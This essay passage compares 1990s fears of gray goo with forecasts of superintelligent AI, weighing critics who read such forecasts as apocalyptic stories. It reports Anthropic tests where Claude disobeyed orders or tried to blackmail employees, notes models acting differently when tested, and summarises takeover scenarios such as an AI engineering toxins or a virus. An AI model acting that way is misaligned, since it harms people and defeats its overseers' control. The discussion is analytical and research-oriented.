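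The economist Robin Hanson accepted Drexler's physics in *My Critique Of Drexler* (Overcoming Bias, around 2013). He guessed that the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology, with one to three centuries to go, but objected that Drexler gave no reason to expect it to arrive suddenly. Jets can circle the world in a day or two, but the first industrial nation did not take over the world. Hanson had made much the same objection to the intelligence explosion in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Both scenarios depend on sudden change, because a slow version of either would give people time to respond.

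AI differs most from nanotechnology in that the systems exist, so researchers, including skeptics about AI risk, can experiment on them. Skeptics about gray goo never had anything to test. Konstantinou mentions situations that Anthropic contrived to see how dangerous its model Claude was, in which Claude disobeyed orders or tried to blackmail employees. Such results are direct evidence that developers do not fully control what they train. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, and he notes that current systems can behave differently when they seem to be in a test.

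Skeptics of gray goo could calculate limits on its growth from known quantities, such as the heat from each kilogram of new machine or the sunlight falling on a square meter. Nobody has found a comparable limit on how fast a mind can improve itself.

### Yudkowsky, from the singularity to a ban

In 1998, in a passage that Konstantinou quotes, Yudkowsky declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity, while allowing that the singularity might "disassemble us for spare atoms". He therefore described this outcome before he came to fear it. He founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to help bring the singularity about, and in May of that year he signed his post on gray goo as a senior associate of Drexler's Foresight Institute.

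He then concluded that a superintelligence would kill everyone unless its makers managed to give it human values. His institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, changed direction with him. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and say the institute aims to reduce the risk that such an explosion would be catastrophic.

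Yudkowsky's view of bans also changed. Freitas had ended his paper by calling for an immediate international moratorium on self-sufficient artificial replicators. Yudkowsky objected that this would draw attention and risk a ban on all nanotechnology, and he preferred voluntary guidelines from Foresight. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares call for an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research.

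His scenarios still included nanotechnology, as a tool an AI would use. In a 2022 essay, "AGI Ruin", he imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory and persuades somebody to mix the resulting proteins. The mixture builds a tiny factory, which makes diamond-like "bacteria" that live on sunlight and air. These are very close to Freitas's gray dust, but an AI directs them. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Freitas's paper and suggests that such replicators could spread unseen and then release a deadly toxin everywhere at once. A footnote repeats the radiation objection from 2000 and concludes that replicators might consume the biosphere in three hours or in thirty days, but "almost surely not three years".

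The supplement also states that this guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument, and the book's story doesn't rely on it. In Konstantinou's summary, an AI called Sable gathers money and influence, sabotages its rivals and, with human help, engineers a virus that causes cancer. The claim that the argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology is mostly fair, since an AI could do enormous harm through biology, hacking or money. But an AI without assemblers would need people to run its power stations and chip factories, perhaps for years, and those people might notice something and act. The objections to molecular nanotechnology therefore weaken the case for a sudden takeover more than the case for a slow one.

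### Did Drexler make the same revision twice?

Drexler founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson in 1986 to prepare society for nanotechnology. Its members discussed safety rules throughout the 1990s and, as Freitas and Merkle recount, settled on formal guidelines in 1999 and 2000. The institute has since moved into AI and has funded AI safety work in areas such as computer security and interactions among many AI systems.

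Drexler himself went to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center for research on large-scale risks that closed in 2024. There he published *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), in which he argued against the usual picture of a single superintelligent agent with its own goals. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a circuit or checking another system's work. Some services would help develop new ones, so AI could still speed up its own progress, but this would happen across a whole research industry, with people involved. Together, the services could do anything a general AI could do, without any of them having the goal of controlling the world.

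This closely resembles the desktop factory. In both cases Drexler keeps the rapid growth but removes the independent entity that was supposed to come with it. He argues that people can have the benefits without that entity, and he focuses instead on how they might misuse what they build.

Drexler revised his own views less on AI than on gray goo. The free-roaming replicator was his idea, and he withdrew it, whereas the single AI agent was mainly other writers' idea. *Engines of Creation* already separated AI systems that do engineering from those that deal with people, and in 1988 Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller described software as a market in which many specialized programs trade services. *Reframing Superintelligence* looks like a return to these ideas.

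The argument also applies less well to AI. A company that sells desktop factories gains nothing by making them able to operate in the wild. A company that sells AI services can gain a lot by joining them into an agent that carries out a long project without constant supervision, because supervision costs money. Drexler claimed only that people did not need such agents to get the benefits of AI, not that the agents were impossible, and companies have built them anyway for convenience.

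### Older and separate roots

The fear of superintelligence predates gray goo and so did not grow out of it. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes Turing's 1951 remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an explosion of machine design might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which states the alignment problem 27 years before *Engines of Creation*.

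Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He expected the machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which resembles the large neural networks used in AI today. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), by 1998 Good thought the word "survival" in his claim should be replaced with "extinction".

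Much of today's technical work on AI safety comes from machine learning, where the original problem was that systems do what their training rewards rather than what their makers intended. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, uses the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't penalize doing so. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare pairs of short video clips, and companies later adapted the method to train chatbots. Neither project depended on assemblers or an intelligence explosion.

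The people overlap even here. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was on the 2017 team. According to Konstantinou, Legg first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk.

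## Does reading a forecast as a story count against it?

The fear of superintelligence resembles much older stories about the end of the world, though it did not grow out of the fear of gray goo. Some critics say this resemblance discredits the forecast, others say it has no bearing on whether the forecast is true, and a few use it to identify the forecast's assumptions.

### The case that it discredits the forecast

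Early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated in the world, longed for a new, heavenly one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, finds the same elements in popular books about robots and AI. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the trouble with the present world is that human bodies learn slowly and die. They expect technological evolution to rescue people from these limits, much as God does in the older texts, and to let them live forever as software. They also expect to resurrect the dead by simulating them.

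Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion, says in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that these predictions matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they affect how the public thinks about robots. Geraci does not call the predictions false.

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) goes further. It describes a typical plot in which a corrupt world receives a prophecy, suffers, is nearly destroyed, and is then rescued and becomes a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the time of suffering, and the researcher who solves alignment is the savior. Thelot concludes that the similarities "indicate that the warnings are of less concern in the making of policy".

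The plot fits less closely than it seems to, because Thelot combines the beliefs of people who disagree with each other. The escape from the body and the age of abundance come mostly from optimists, while the threat of extinction comes from pessimists such as Yudkowsky, who expects no paradise afterward.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, brings a similar charge against the academic study of existential risk, meaning threats to the survival of humanity. He calls speculation about advanced AI "utterly frivolous but not harmless". His best argument, which doesn't depend on any likeness to religion, is that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to measure how close a machine is to superintelligence. The arrival of superintelligence would also be a unique event, so forecasters have no past cases to check their predictions against. These are good reasons to distrust any confident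 probability, including zero.

Grba is less convincing on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the worry. Bostrom worries that an AI would seek power as a means to some other goal. Grba objects that software with a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, which doesn't address Bostrom's concern. Much of the rest of Grba's case is about the forecasters, who are mostly white, male and well funded, and whose allies included the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. These facts may affect whom a reader trusts, but they are weak evidence about what a machine would do.

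Nordmann (2007), a critic of nanotechnology's ethicists, made the most careful version of the case. *If and Then* describes how a writer opens with a remote possibility, moves to a consequence that needs attention now, and by the end of the sentence no longer treats the possibility as conditional. A writer might argue, for instance, that if molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years, then society must prepare for an economy of abundance.

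Nordmann also shows how a trend line can hide the "if". In 2002, paralyzed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, similar progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that nobody had shown that picking out letters by concentrating was a step toward transmitting thoughts. He thought such speculation was harmful because "ethical concern is a scarce resource" and people were directing it at imaginary technologies instead of existing ones.

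Nordmann accused Bostrom of the same trick. Bostrom had written in 2006 that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann answered that this treats the lack of a disproof as a reason for belief, as creationists do. But Bostrom had only asked people to consider the possibility, and his request looks more reasonable than Nordmann's reply now that AI systems write software and prove new theorems.

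Nordmann's own standards are still useful. He contrasts speculative ethics with global warming, where people first checked that the trend was real and then argued about what to do. He also says that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it supports research somebody is already funding. In 2007 that test would have excluded most talk of superintelligence, but it no longer does, because several companies now raise money to build superintelligence.

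### The case that origins are irrelevant

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because experiments support it, regardless of how he got the idea.

After hearing the philosopher David Chalmers lecture on the singularity, Massimo Pigliucci wrote on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that Chalmers's problem was that "he reads too much science fiction" and could not recover his disbelief afterward. Even if that were true, it would not show which step of Chalmers's argument fails.

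Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, argues that people will build human-level AI within centuries, that AI smarter than any human will follow within decades, and that superintelligence will follow within decades of that. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. Someone who rejects the conclusion must deny one of these claims and accept whatever else follows from denying it.

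Chalmers acknowledges the link with fiction and names John Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932) as a forerunner. A journal later published 26 responses to his article, one of which traced its ideas through works of science fiction. Chalmers replied that very few of those works contain an intelligence explosion; most just feature a very clever machine. He also counted seven wholehearted skeptics among the commentators and found that only three had engaged with his argument in detail.

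In his reply, Chalmers also answers Nordmann's point about scarce concern. He thinks that if the chance of a singularity this century is even 1 percent, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would still leave millions to think about the environment. This answer works for small numbers of researchers but less well for a legislature, which can pass only so many laws in a year.

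Yudkowsky addressed the same charge in a 2007 blog post, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. When he brought up advanced AI, people often responded by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He refused to reason from either film, because screenwriters invent the events in films rather than observing them. By the same reasoning, a film in which machines kill everyone can't be evidence that real machines won't.

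This defense is limited because Chalmers's argument ends with the arrival of superintelligence, and an optimist could accept all of it. To predict human extinction, a forecaster needs further premises about what goals the machine would have and whether anyone could stop it.

The origin of a belief also matters when we are relying on someone's word. If a neighbor who has been watching horror films all night reports a prowler in the garden, the films are a fair reason to doubt the report, but not to ignore footprints. Many people who worry about AI have never examined the arguments and rely on experts who have. If those experts believe in the danger mainly because they grew up on science fiction, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, but this doesn't change how good the arguments are.

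### The case that it makes the forecast clearer

José López is more interested in how a forecast persuades people than in whether it is true. In *Bridging the Gaps* (2004), he uses the literary-critical term "novum" for the invention that a science fiction writer adds to the world and from which the rest of the story follows. The story's world feels believable because every part of it fits the novum, but that coherence doesn't show that the novum is possible.

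López finds this structure in *Engines of Creation*, where Drexler redescribes everything in terms that suit the assembler. He presents all technology, from flint arrowheads to aluminum spaceships, as a way of arranging atoms, and illness as a bad arrangement of them. He argues that molecular machines must work because living cells already contain them. When the assembler appears, it looks like the next step in a process as old as life.

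Respected figures in the field did the same. López examines a 2003 report, edited by Roco and his colleague William Sims Bainbridge, in which the novum is the merging of nanotechnology, biology, computing and brain science. Contributors expected this merger to end poverty and to produce the Communicator, a device that would remove barriers between people and might eventually link their brains directly.

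López objects to the way the novum narrows debate, but says he does not want to discredit the science. If the future is inevitable, people have little left to decide. If one invention drives all social change, solutions that need no invention, such as a different law or a fairer tax, drop out of the discussion. Critics often make the same mistake, because the easiest way to oppose a technological utopia is to keep its novum and write an unhappy ending. López's examples are Joy's essay and Drexler's own account of gray goo.

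López does not discuss AI risk, but his method can be applied to AI risk scenarios. In a story where one AI takes over the world, superintelligence is the novum, and the reader can ask what the writer has kept fixed while the AI improves. The writer may have overlooked, for example, that other AI systems could expose it, or that a government might shut it down after the first serious accident. A forecaster who has good answers to such objections ends up with a stronger forecast, so raising them does not in itself refute the forecast.

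Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert (2026), in *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*, call artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, a "sociotechnical fiction", meaning a claim that is not yet a fact but that scientists and investors treat as one. Such claims appear in white papers and investment portfolios, where readers don't expect fiction, and so they affect what gets funded. This usefully describes how the claims gain influence, but the word "fiction" is misleading. Their other examples include nuclear fusion, which powers the sun, so the label doesn't show whether superintelligence is possible.

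These positions conflict less than they appear to. Reading a forecast as a story can provide no evidence against its argument but still give some reason to doubt the people who repeat it, and it can be a good way to find what both have left out. The remaining disagreements are mostly about facts.

### Is a vivid story evidence of falsehood?

A forecast's resemblance to an apocalyptic story is evidence against it only if such stories gather around false forecasts more often than around true ones, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a forecast a 10 percent chance of being true before noticing the resemblance, and that such stories surround 80 percent of true forecasts of this kind and 90 percent of false ones. Noticing the resemblance should then lower the reader's estimate to about 9 percent.

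Suppose 100 of 1,000 forecasts are true, and stories surround 80 of the true ones and 810 of the 900 false ones. Then 80 of the 890 forecasts with a story are true, or about 9 percent. Since 10 percent of all the forecasts are true, a reader who learns that a forecast comes with a story has learned almost nothing about whether it is true.

Now suppose that stories surround only 40 percent of true forecasts and 80 percent of false ones. Then 40 of the 760 forecasts surrounded by stories are true, or about 5 percent. The reader's confidence has fallen by about half, but this is far from a refutation. The probability would fall to 1 percent only if stories were eleven times as common around false forecasts as around true ones.

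Nobody knows the real figures. The gap may well not be large, because people tell stories about any technology that might change the world, including the ones that do. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, 31 years before Hiroshima.

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 failed predictions of the apocalypse, but this is weaker evidence for the other side than it looks. At most one prediction of the end of the world can come true, and no one would survive to record it. Most of the entries also come from religious prophecy and include no mechanism that an engineer could examine.

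A better test would use forecasts of large changes that leave survivors. Researchers could collect several hundred old predictions about technologies such as aircraft, nuclear weapons, cloning and the internet, and ask readers who don't know the outcomes to rate how closely each prediction follows a familiar plot. If the storylike forecasts failed far more often than less storylike ones about equally dramatic changes, Thelot's inference would have some support.

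### Is nanotechnology the right comparison?

Ball argues in *Techno-pipe dreams* that reading a forecast as a story does count against it. He says people feared gray goo in the late 1990s as they fear superintelligent AI today, and he quotes Kurzweil's prediction that nanotechnology-based devices in the 2020s would make almost any product from cheap raw materials. Three years of the decade remain, and nobody has built such a device.

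This record should lower a reader's trust in Kurzweil's predicted dates, and perhaps in those of others who expected both technologies. But it is a single case, and nuclear weapons are a counterexample, since they also went from fiction to physics and were built. The comparison with nanotechnology is useful only if AI faces similar obstacles, and AI developers have already overcome the one that stopped gray goo, which was building a working system at all.

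In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their makers did not intend. METR thought this was probably right, but mostly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to make the models behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was unsure that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

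A skeptic can fairly point out that METR agreed the risk was low, but its reason is less reassuring than the one for gray goo, which is harmless because nobody can make it. If AI models are safe mainly because they are not yet capable enough to do great harm, that protection weakens as they improve, and companies are spending heavily to improve them. On this evidence, nanotechnology is a poor guide to whether dangerous AI will arrive. It may be a better guide to predicted dates and to scenarios in which an AI needs assemblers to win.

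METR's review doesn't show that a superintelligence would turn on people, and no test of present models could show that directly. Two kinds of result would still narrow the disagreement. One is whether models misbehave more or less as they become more capable, measured in situations they can't recognize as tests. The other is how often blind audits succeed, where one team trains a harmful aim into a model and another team has to find it. Low-risk findings would deserve much more trust if misbehavior kept falling and auditors kept finding the planted aim, but they would mean little if auditors usually missed it.

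### Do the stories change what happens?

Milburn thinks that stories about nanotechnology helped create research programs, and the UC Davis center says something similar about AI. Geraci gives a political example. Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favor of a nanotechnology bill that became law in 2003, and Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on the field. That is a strong causal claim, and he offers little evidence of what Congress would have spent otherwise.

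Language models add a second route, which researchers can test experimentally. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict an enormous amount of text. Some of that text describes how AI systems behave, and much of this is about AI systems that lie or rebel. Developers then train the model further to act as an AI assistant, and it might draw on those descriptions in that role.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026). They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying how much of the text discussed AI behaving well or badly, and measured how often each model chose the misaligned option in test scenarios. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models choose it more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened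 these effects but did not remove them.

The fall from 45 to 9 percent is large, and the researchers can attribute it to the training text because they controlled that text. But their models were small by 2026 standards. They also wrote the extra documents for the experiment, so the result doesn't show how much harm ordinary novels and news articles do. And choosing an answer in a short scenario is easier than behaving well through a long task with real tools.

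Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found a related effect in larger models, at a later stage of training (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026). Stories about AIs behaving well improved the behavior of older Claude models, as did documents about the company's written principles for Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas brought its own misbehavior close to zero on a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training a model on cases very like the test also improved its score, but it did no better in separate audits. Learning from reasons and examples apparently generalized better than learning the right answers to test-like cases.

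This differs from the feedback that Milburn describes. In his account, a story persuades people, who then vote for a budget or choose a career, and it mainly affects whether the technology gets built. In the training experiments, the text changes the model directly, even if nobody believes the story, and it affects the behavior of a machine that its developers were going to build anyway. Stories about gray goo could not have worked this way, because an assembler would not learn from text.

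A frightening story can make people more careful, though similar stories in training data may make a model slightly worse. That is a poor reason to stop publishing warnings, because developers can filter the training data or add better examples, and people still need the warnings to decide what to build.

To find out how much this matters, a developer would have to repeat the pretraining experiment on one of its largest models. It would use human-written text, complete the usual later training, and test the model on long tasks. If removing stories of AI rebellion made no difference there, the effect would be limited to small models. The social route is harder to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened without *Engines of Creation*. Historians could still compare fields that had similar technical prospects but different amounts of publicity, and see whether the better-publicized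 fields received more funding.
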